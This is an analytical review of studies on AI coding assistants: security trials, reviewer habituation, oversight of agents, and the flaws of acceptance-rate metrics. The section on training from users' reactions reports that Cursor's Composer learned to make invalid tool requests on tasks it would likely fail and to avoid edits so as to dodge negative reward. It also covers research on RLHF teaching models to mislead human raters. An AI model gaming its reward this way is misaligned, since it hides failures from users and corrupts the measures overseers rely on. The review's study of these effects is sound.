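Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran one of the first trials on security. They randomly assigned 33 people to use Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 to work without AI. Only 15% of participants were professionals. On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the AI group wrote secure code. In a database task, 36% of the AI group wrote code that was open to attack, compared with 7% of the group without AI. The AI group was also more likely to believe its code was secure.

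Across all five tasks, the AI group's odds of writing secure code were about half those of the other group (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.28 to 1.02). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper's summary describes the AI group's code as significantly less secure, which holds for some individual tasks but not for all five combined.

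Besides measuring a total effect, Perry and colleagues watched the recordings and noted whether each security mistake came from the AI, the internet or the participant. This shows which mistakes people took from the assistant, but it does not give f, because the researchers did not count the insecure suggestions that people rejected.

A newer trial found no significant effect on security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one Java task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and everyone produced working code for it. The other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22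 without it, a difference of 45 percentage points (confidence interval about 18 to 65).

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although participants knew that the researchers would assess security. For instance, nobody's code for the encrypted connection checked that the server's name matched its security certificate. Only two participants deliberately mentioned security in their prompts, and most did not realise that their code was insecure.

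The lack of a significant effect doesn't mean that Copilot is safe. If nobody writes fully secure code unaided, an assistant can't lower the number who do. Mousavi and colleagues therefore also counted specific flaws, but several appeared in every program, which left little room for a difference. They assessed only code that worked or nearly worked, so the Gmail comparison leaves out more of the people who struggled without Copilot. The remaining participants without Copilot may have been unusually skilled.

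The developers could have got more help from Copilot. When the researchers later asked it to improve the code based on security best practices, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an insecure or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks, but none of the flaws in the Gmail programs.

### How far the results apply

| Trial | Participants | Work | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Own tasks, 2 hours on average | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 |
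| METR, late 2025 | 57 experienced developers | Own tasks | Newer tools, including agents |
| Borg and colleagues | 151, mostly professionals | One feature, planned for 2–4 hours | Late-2024 completion and chat tools |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Two tasks in 35 minutes | Chat with GPT-4o |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69, including 14 professionals | Two tasks of up to 75 minutes | Participants' choice |
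| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Five tasks in 2 hours | Codex |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Two tasks in 2 hours | Copilot with GPT-4o |

Students may accept more output than professionals. In Perry and colleagues' database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the AI's outputs, while those with it copied 7%. But experience did not protect people in every trial. The professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' trial also wrote insecure code, and Shen and Tamkin found lower quiz scores with AI at every level of experience.

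The small size of the tasks probably matters more. Martin-Lopez and colleagues deliberately chose familiar kinds of program that language models handle well, so participants may have seen few wrong outputs. METR's first group worked on large projects with unwritten rules that the AI had no access to. This may help to explain why AI more than doubled how much people completed in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' trial but slowed people down in METR's.

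Most participants used the assistant for no more than a few hours. They had little time to learn its weaknesses or to grow careless, and no time to discover that code they had accepted was causing problems.

The models used in these trials are also out of date. Newer ones make fewer but possibly subtler mistakes, so the total effect could have increased or decreased even if developers behave as they did before.

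Selective participation will be the hardest of these problems to fix. Of the 449 people who signed up for Borg and colleagues' experiment, 151 completed it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Warnings reduced this only to about 25% in the second pilot, and the researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. Even when people comply, those who use AI every day may be out of practice without it, so a trial now partly measures how much worse they do when the assistant is taken away.

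### Adding a group that sees wrong output

A trial could isolate overreliance by including a group that sees output the researchers know to be wrong. Suppose researchers randomly assign developers to three groups, all of which have to write the discount function. The second and third groups use the same editor and believe that they have the same assistant. The figures are invented:

| Group | What developers see | Share who submit a faulty function |
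|---|---|---|
| 1 | No assistant | 20% |
| 2 | A correct suggestion | 4% |
| 3 | `return price - percent` | 50% |

The value of f for this error is the share of group 3 who accept the line. The harm from the suggestion is measured by comparing group 3 with group 1, the developers working alone. Faulty functions are 30 percentage points more common in group 3, so the suggestion caused mistakes that people would not otherwise have made. Comparing groups 3 and 2 separates the effect of wrong output from the effect of having an assistant, because the two groups differ only in whether the suggestion is correct.

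An ordinary trial with two groups could miss this harm. If the assistant were wrong for 10% of developers, 8.6% of its users would submit a faulty function (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%). That is less than half the rate without an assistant, so the trial would correctly show that the assistant reduced defects, even though half the people who saw the wrong line submitted a faulty function. If the assistant were wrong for 35%, the two groups would have almost the same defect rate and the trial would show no effect.

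Oh and colleagues' security experiment had the equivalent of groups 1 and 3, but no group that saw secure suggestions. A study with all three groups would need only about 39 developers per group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 20% and 50% in this example.

If each developer did several tasks, researchers would need to give everyone with an assistant a random mix of right and wrong suggestions, as in other planted-error experiments.

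## Whether reviewers check agents' code less over time

Code review records cover months, unlike most trials. In some of these records, reviewers approve agents' pull requests more often over time.

There are three possible explanations. The agents may have improved, so more of their code deserves approval. Reviewers may have learned when to trust the agents and stopped questioning changes that were fine. Or reviewers may have become habituated, checking less because they have done it so often, not because they have evidence that less checking is needed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites older research on similar effects, in which people get worse at monitoring something the longer they do it and respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones.

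### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 pull requests from an agent and approves 60. Six months later, the same reviewer approves 70 out of 100. Each explanation could produce that rise:

| | Right pull requests approved (h) | Wrong pull requests approved (f) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 60 |
| Later, if the agent improved | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 |
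| Later, if the reviewer learned to recognise good changes | 58 of 60 (97%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 70 |
| Later, if the reviewer became habituated | 48 of 60 (80%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 70 |

To tell these apart, researchers need ground truth for a sample of pull requests from each period, including ones that reviewers did not approve.

A rise in f can have causes other than habituation. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a reviewer may sensibly read less closely and so approve a larger share of the few wrong changes that remain. Researchers therefore also need to measure how closely reviewers check the code and find out what evidence reviewers had about the agent's accuracy.

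An experiment could distinguish learning from habituation more clearly. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to an agent that is wrong either 2% or 20% of the time, and tell them after each review whether the code was right. Checking should fall mainly in the 2% group if reviewers are learning, and in both groups if they are becoming habituated.

### Repeat reviewers of agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects. Together these people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the early period to 36.8% in the late one, with 52% of reviewers becoming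 more approving and 28% becoming less so.

These percentages are shares of reviews, not of pull requests, and more than half of the reviews in the study contained only comments. A reviewer who submits two comment-only reviews on every pull request before approving it has an approval rate of 33%. If that reviewer starts submitting only one, the rate rises to 50%, although they approve every pull request in both periods.

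Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. People whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues consider this the best evidence for habituation, because they would expect that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely.

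But better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals, because reviewers would find fewer faults. Comments also don't show everything reviewers checked. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A reviewer who uses AI this way may check a change thoroughly and leave no comment.

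The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Pull requests may have spent most of that time in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, approval should depend more on the date than on how many reviews a person had done. They fitted a statistical model for each reviewer and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. However, a reviewer's experience always grows as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the models had little data to separate the two effects.

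*Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that approval rose steadily and that the language of the comments did not deteriorate. The steady rise is consistent with all three explanations, whereas a sudden jump after a new model's release would have suggested better agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

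### The larger figure of 14.5 points

The paper also reports that the approval rate rose 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. This rise is larger than the one from 30.1% to 36.8% mostly because the smaller figure compares early and late periods instead of the first and last tenths. The average approval rate rises only 7.4 points, from 29.3% across the first five tenths to 36.7% across the last five.

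A changing mix of reviewers could also have inflated the larger figure, depending on how Yu and colleagues formed the tenths, which their description leaves unclear. If they divided each person's reviews into ten equal parts, everybody contributes to every tenth and the mix hardly changes. They may instead have listed everyone's first reviews, then everyone's second reviews and so on, and cut the whole list into ten. In that case, people with few reviews drop out along the way, and the last tenth would probably come mostly from the 52 people who had done at least 50 reviews. If those people had always approved more often than the others, the pooled rate would rise without anyone becoming more lenient.

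The close match between the tenths and the early and late periods slightly favours the harmless reading. Yu and colleagues say a paired statistical test rules out a change in the mix of reviewers, but the test compares each person's early and late reviews, so it supports only the smaller rise. The safest estimate gives every reviewer equal weight. By that measure, approval rose 6.1 points, from 30.5% to 36.6%. A changing mix cannot explain this rise because the same 400 people are in both periods.

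### Comparing with projects that have no agents

Reviewers might have become more lenient even without agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tests this using 669 developers in 103 repositories from AIDev. It compares their behaviour before and after their projects adopted agents with the behaviour of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

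The method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure the change in each group, then subtract one from the other. With invented approval rates, it works like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt agents | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Projects without agents | 42% | 50% | +8 points |

Approval rose by 10 points with agents (first row) and by 8 points without them, so the estimated effect of agents is 2 points.

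The two groups can start at different levels, but they need to have *parallel trends*, meaning that without agents, the projects that adopted them would have changed by the same amount as the others. This would fail if, for example, growing projects were both more likely to adopt agents and already short of reviewers. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before adoption, but they can't observe how the adopting projects would have changed afterwards without agents.

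Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in projects both with and without agents, and therefore attributes these changes to wider trends in software development. The changes Awan links to agents are mostly encouraging. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and developers' testing improved slightly.

Yu and colleagues instead compared agents' pull requests with those that people had written in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' code about 10 points more often. Treated as a difference-in-differences, this is an effect of about 17 points, but roughly half of it comes from a fall in approval of people's code, to 29.1%. If agents had taken over the routine changes, people would have been left with the harder ones, and approval of their code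 would have fallen even if reviewers had not changed.

| | Yu and colleagues | Awan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | People's pull requests in the same repositories | Developers in repositories without agents |
| Question it helps to answer | Do reviewers treat agents' code differently? | Would review have changed anyway? |
| Main weakness | Agents may change which tasks people do | Developers may use AI that leaves no trace in the repository |

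Awan's comparison is better suited to testing whether agents changed review as a whole. However, if developers in the comparison group were using AI without disclosing it, the method would subtract part of any effect.

Both studies could be right. Before a project adopts agents, people write all the code under review, so Awan's comparison covers review in general. Reviewers might be as careful with most code as reviewers on other projects, yet grow more lenient with agents' code. But the studies seem to disagree about code written by people, which the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved less often over time.

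Findings from other studies of review also conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for those without. The fall in both groups fits a general trend, although some pull requests without traces of AI probably contained AI-written code too. Comments per line can also fall because pull requests get longer.

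By contrast, *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026) describes a difference-in-differences study of 11,097 repositories in which review depth rose by 5.3% after projects adopted agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every quarter, but that agents' generally received more comments. It suggests that developers may be giving agents more suitable tasks or reviewers may have become quicker at evaluating agents' work.

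Neither Yu and colleagues nor Awan tracked whether the code was getting better, which can be measured at least roughly. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) measured automated warnings, duplicated code and complexity every month in projects that adopted agents. Combining such measures with each reviewer's history would help test whether approval rose because the code improved. These measures would still miss an error like `return price - percent`, because the line is short and simple.

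### When reviewers run out of time

Reviewers may also check less because they have too much to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

Figures for individual reviewers make this look less like habituation. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done the same amount of detailed reviewing while handling many more pull requests. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too many of the agents' changes. That might help with habituation, but a team whose reviewers are all short of time needs more reviewers or fewer pull requests.

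Reviewers at the company also did not seem to approve AI-written code without checking it. After the company set its target of doubling output, pull requests with an AI label received about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests, after adjusting for size and month. The labeled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. However, the label was not assigned at random, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried it.

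He and colleagues looked for damage by counting reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, either across the company or after individual developers adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of pull requests grew faster, to 1.8 times. More importantly, reverts, like other records of later defects, leave out mistakes that nobody notices, so less careful checking could even reduce the number of reverts.

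### How experienced users supervise an agent

Approving a finished change is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code while it works:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets the agent take every action without asking | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
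| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, giving up routine approvals could improve oversight, because users can focus on the actions that matter instead of approving harmless ones.

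The same figures could reflect worse oversight. Suppose that 10 of a new user's 100 turns go wrong and the user stops 5 of them. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so 30 turns in 100 go wrong, and the user stops 9. The interruption rate has risen from 5% to 9%, but the share of bad turns that the user stops has fallen from 50% to 30%. If only 10 of the experienced user's turns had gone wrong, stopping 9 would have raised that share to 90%. Interruption rates alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

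Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The comparison by experience may also mix different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from their first week, while more doubtful users may have stopped using it. Following the same accounts over time would show how much individuals changed.

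Part of the rise may also reflect users discovering that they could turn off manual approval, which was on by default at the time. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, so a similar comparison today would partly measure who had changed the setting back.

Some evidence suggests that the agent itself improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Better code may explain part of the drop, but people also started using the agent for other work, such as data analysis and writing, which would lower the share anyway.

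The same report suggests that delegating more to an agent is not necessarily careless. Each prompt from an expert typically set off 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. Sessions with users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the two ratings may not be fully independent. Still, people who know a subject well may be able to delegate more because they give better instructions and know what to verify.

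### Learning requires feedback

Reviewers can learn how far to trust an agent only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this feedback matters. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant, and could change their answers. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the early conversations, depending on the group. Only some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation.

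| | Relied on an assistant that had been right | Relied on an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to ignore the bad assistant when they got feedback, but without feedback they followed it about as readily as the good one. The difference between 38% and 48% is not evidence that they preferred bad advice. Reliance also tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes, rather than build up as the assistant proved reliable.

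Developers have an advantage over these participants because they can run the code. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and five conversations are too few to reveal habituation.

Reviewers get incomplete feedback on the code they approve, and it tends to make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose a reviewer approves `return price - percent` as the code for a percentage discount, and the next few orders all cost 100. The discounted prices are correct, nobody complains, and the reviewer has one more reason to trust the agent. If a customer reports a wrong price a month later, a different developer may fix it without telling the reviewer. A reviewer can gain confidence over hundreds of reviews like this without learning how often the agent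 is wrong, so experience alone is weak evidence that their trust is justified. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on later defects, which would supply some of the missing feedback.

### Approvals that agents submit

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that an approval can come from an agent, although all studies of approval rates assume that a person decided to approve. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit analysis software, and ran many Claude Code sessions through his own GitHub account. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version of the product, excluding those by bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), an agent submitted the only such approval through Manji's account.

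GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Some relayed his own decisions, and he left others to agents he had told to review the code critically. He didn't record which were which, so nobody can tell how many of the 71 changes a person decided to accept.

These figures come from one small company that uses agents unusually heavily, and they don't show how common the practice is. But anyone who repeated Yu and colleagues' analysis on similar records could mistake a growing number of approvals by agents for a person becoming more lenient.

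## Why acceptance data can mislead about an assistant's quality

Companies often judge an assistant by its acceptance rate because the tool records it automatically while people do their ordinary work. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that the rate also reflects how useful people find the assistant. The researchers, who worked at GitHub, matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to four weeks of their usage data. They asked users how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and averaged the answers.

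Acceptance rate correlated better with this average (r = 0.24) than any other usage measure Ziegler and colleagues tested. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the average. The researchers propose that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer rewrites much of it.

The study found that users who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive, but this doesn't imply that an assistant with a higher acceptance rate is better. The correlation was 0.24, which means that acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how productive users felt. Feeling productive is also different from being productive, as METR's 2025 trial showed. Finally, everybody in the survey used the same model, so it didn't compare assistants.

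In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller model's. This difference in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 also reduced coding time, and its acceptance rate was 15%, so the two models that saved time had the highest and lowest acceptance rates of the three.

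### How a worse assistant can get a higher rate

Let q be the share of an assistant's outputs that are right. Developers accept a share h of the right outputs and a share f of the wrong ones, so the acceptance rate A is:

A = qh + (1 − q)f

The first term counts right outputs that developers accept, and the second counts wrong ones. Here is what happens to 100 outputs from each of two invented assistants:

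| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are right (q) | 70% | 60% |
| Share of right outputs accepted (h) | 90% | 95% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted (f) | 30% | 60% |
| Right outputs accepted | 63 | 57 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 9 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate (A) | 72% | 81% |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 12.5% | 30% |

Y is wrong more often than X, and developers accept more than twice as many wrong outputs from it, yet its acceptance rate is nine points higher. Y's rate is higher mainly because its mistakes are harder to see. If developers had caught Y's mistakes as often as X's (f = 30%), Y's acceptance rate would have been 69%, below X's.

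Acceptance rate is a fair guide to quality when h and f are the same for both assistants and h is greater than f. Someone who knew h and f could then work out q:

q = (A − f) ÷ (h − f)

For X this gives (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70, which is correct. But a company that used X's values of h and f for Y would calculate that Y was right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

The formula also shows that the acceptance rate responds little to quality when developers are poor at spotting mistakes. If q rises by 10 percentage points, A rises by 10 × (h − f) percentage points, which is 6 for X and 3.5 for Y. For a developer like Ben, who accepts 80% of both right and wrong outputs, the acceptance rate would stay at 80% whatever the assistant's quality.

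Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to the same model, and warn that it is less valid after substantial changes to how the tool works. The formula supports this advice, since a small change is less likely to affect h and f. But a small change could still make a model's mistakes more plausible.

### Different users and different tasks

Two groups of developers can have different acceptance rates with the same assistant because their habits differ. Jiang and colleagues, who used past acceptance rates to predict developers' decisions, found no significant difference between accepted and rejected suggestions in length or in similarity to the preceding code. The researchers had no measure of whether a suggestion was right, so this finding doesn't mean developers ignored quality.

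Experience can have opposite effects on how often developers accept code from different tools. In a study of tens of thousands of its users, Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept inline suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Based on acceptance rates, a company with mostly senior staff could therefore conclude that the agent was better, while one with mostly junior staff could conclude that inline completion was better.

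Acceptance rates also vary slightly with when people code. Among American users in Ziegler and colleagues' data, the rate was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The difference seems to be due to different people coding at those times, because users who normally worked only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend.

The type of task makes a larger difference to acceptance rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents in the AIDev dataset. Maintainers, the people who run a project, merged 82.1% of the requests that changed documentation but 66.1% of those that added features. Suppose two agents both have these rates. If documentation makes up 60% of the first agent's requests and 10% of the second's, and the rest add features, their overall rates are 76% and 68%.

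Comparing agents on one kind of task at a time removes this problem. In Pinna and colleagues' data, Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than Codex (61.6% against 77.9%) but a slightly higher one for requests that changed tests, although this reversal was not statistically significant. The mix of documentation and features explains little of the overall gap. Documentation made up between 9% and 17% of each agent's requests, a difference that would change the overall rate by little more than one percentage point. Most of the gap came from other differences, such as in bug fixes, where maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's requests and 45.6% of Devin's.

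Those figures still don't control for which projects used each agent or how strictly people reviewed its work. Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews, compared with 1.39 for Codex's. Codex may have needed fewer reviews because its code was better, or it may have had a higher acceptance rate because fewer people looked for faults.

An agent's merge rate can depend as much on which pull requests are sampled as on which agent is chosen. Pinna and colleagues counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and found that maintainers merged 68% of Copilot's. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a merge rate of 45% for Copilot.

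### Interface settings

Companies can raise an acceptance rate without changing the code an assistant writes. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the developer accepts the first. Suppose developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. After the change, they see 100 first halves and accept 30, then see and accept the 30 matching second halves. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46% (60 of 130), although the developers have accepted the same code.

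Defaults can also raise the rate, as when an editor automatically marks an agent's edits as kept.

Another important setting is how eagerly the assistant makes suggestions. GitHub tested three updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions by giving some users the new version and others the old one. Multiplying the change in how often suggestions appeared by the change in acceptance rate gives a rough figure for how many suggestions people accepted:

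| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose most in November, when the number of accepted suggestions fell slightly. April's update was the best by number of accepted suggestions but had the smallest rise in acceptance rate. The May and November updates could still be improvements, because users got about as many suggestions they wanted with fewer interruptions, and hid suggestions less often. But the higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the suggestions were more often correct.

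### What filtering removes

Some tools predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion and withhold those likely to be rejected. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that makes this prediction before the language model generates a suggestion. The filter uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent decisions, and blocks the request if the estimated chance of acceptance is 10% or less.

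| | Before the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Blocked | 0 | 768 |
| Suggestions generated | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Acceptance rate | 18.4% | 34.2% |

Removing suggestions cannot account for the whole rise. The filter blocked 35% of requests. If it had blocked 35% of the earlier requests without losing any accepted suggestions, the acceptance rate would have risen from 18.4% to 28.4%, which leaves six points unexplained. With fewer interruptions, developers may have become more willing to accept the suggestions they did see. They may also have grown used to the tool or had easier work, since the two periods ran one after the other. Only nine developers used the tool regularly.

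Nobody knows what the 768 blocked suggestions would have contained, because the model never generated them. In a test on past data, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. If it performed equally well in use, developers would have accepted about 18 of the blocked suggestions, which is a small loss for 768 fewer interruptions.

However, the filter's most influential signal was how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions. The filter will therefore tend to show fewer to a careful developer who has just rejected several wrong ones, while it keeps showing suggestions to a colleague who accepts nearly everything. The acceptance rate then rises partly because the less critical developer's decisions make up more of the total.

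Training a filter on acceptance also doesn't teach it to remove mistakes that developers miss. Suppose a perfect filter for assistant X blocked all 28 outputs that developers would have rejected. They would accept all 72 that remained, including the same 9 wrong ones. The acceptance rate would rise from 72% to 100%, but 12.5% of accepted outputs would still be wrong. The false-acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 100%, because the filter would have removed every mistake that developers used to catch. Researchers therefore can't compare f between two assistants if only one filters its output.

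*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the drawbacks of filtering. The researchers, who worked at JetBrains, compared groups of users with and without a filter at the same time, so changes over time could not explain the results.

| Language | Change in acceptance rate | Change in share of code written by completion |
|---|---|---|
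| Java | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Python | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Kotlin | +47.6% | −13.9% |

None of the three falls in completed code was statistically significant by itself, and each comparison had fewer than 300 users. But the filter probably did reduce how much code the assistant contributed, because all three comparisons showed a fall and hiding suggestions would be expected to cause one. The system also blocked code that could not compile, so part of the rise in acceptance may reflect better output.

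### Training on users' reactions

Once a company trains its model to win acceptance, the model may find ways to raise the measure without writing better code. The clearest public accounts come from the company behind Cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a method that gives each of the completion model's decisions a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to earn more of it. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

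0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The code's correctness matters only if it affects the user's decision. If 30% of developers accept `return price - percent`, that suggestion earns an average reward of 0.05, so training will encourage it. If only 20% accept a correct but unfamiliar line, it loses 0.05 on average, so training will discourage it.

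The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and possible follow-up suggestions. The company collects data on each new version for up to two hours before the next adjustment, which leaves little time for anyone to discover a hidden bug. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). As with GitHub's May update, the reported gain was mostly that users had fewer suggestions to dismiss.

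The company trains Composer, its agent model, in a similar way and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two unwanted behaviours. The training process originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests during tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. The company fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The company noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

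Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, since they are trying to get something done. This is reasonable for failures that users notice, and both unwanted behaviours were noticeable because they left either a broken request or a missing edit. If Composer instead learned to write bugs that users overlooked, more edits would stay in the code and fewer users would complain, so the company's two measures would improve. Before each release, the company also runs the model on test tasks, which could catch some of these bugs.

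GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also considers how many accepted characters stay in the code. This may discourage trivial suggestions, but measures of length can favour suggestions that are too long. An early version of the new model wrote long completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

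*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that training a model on human approval can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers. A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), attributes much of that result to flaws in the experiment and failed to reproduce it in the one setting it tested. It still accepts that the risk is real, especially when companies train on users' feedback.

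### Retention and randomised comparisons

Retention is the share of accepted code still in place after a set time, so it reflects some of the mistakes that developers discover later. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor uses retention, which it calls "Keep Rate", to compare versions of its agent. But like acceptance, retention can miss mistakes that are hard to see. Suppose developers later remove 3 of the wrong outputs they accepted from each of the two invented assistants and keep everything else. Retention is 96% for both (69 of 72 for X and 78 of 81 for Y), although 6 wrong outputs remain from X and 21 from Y.

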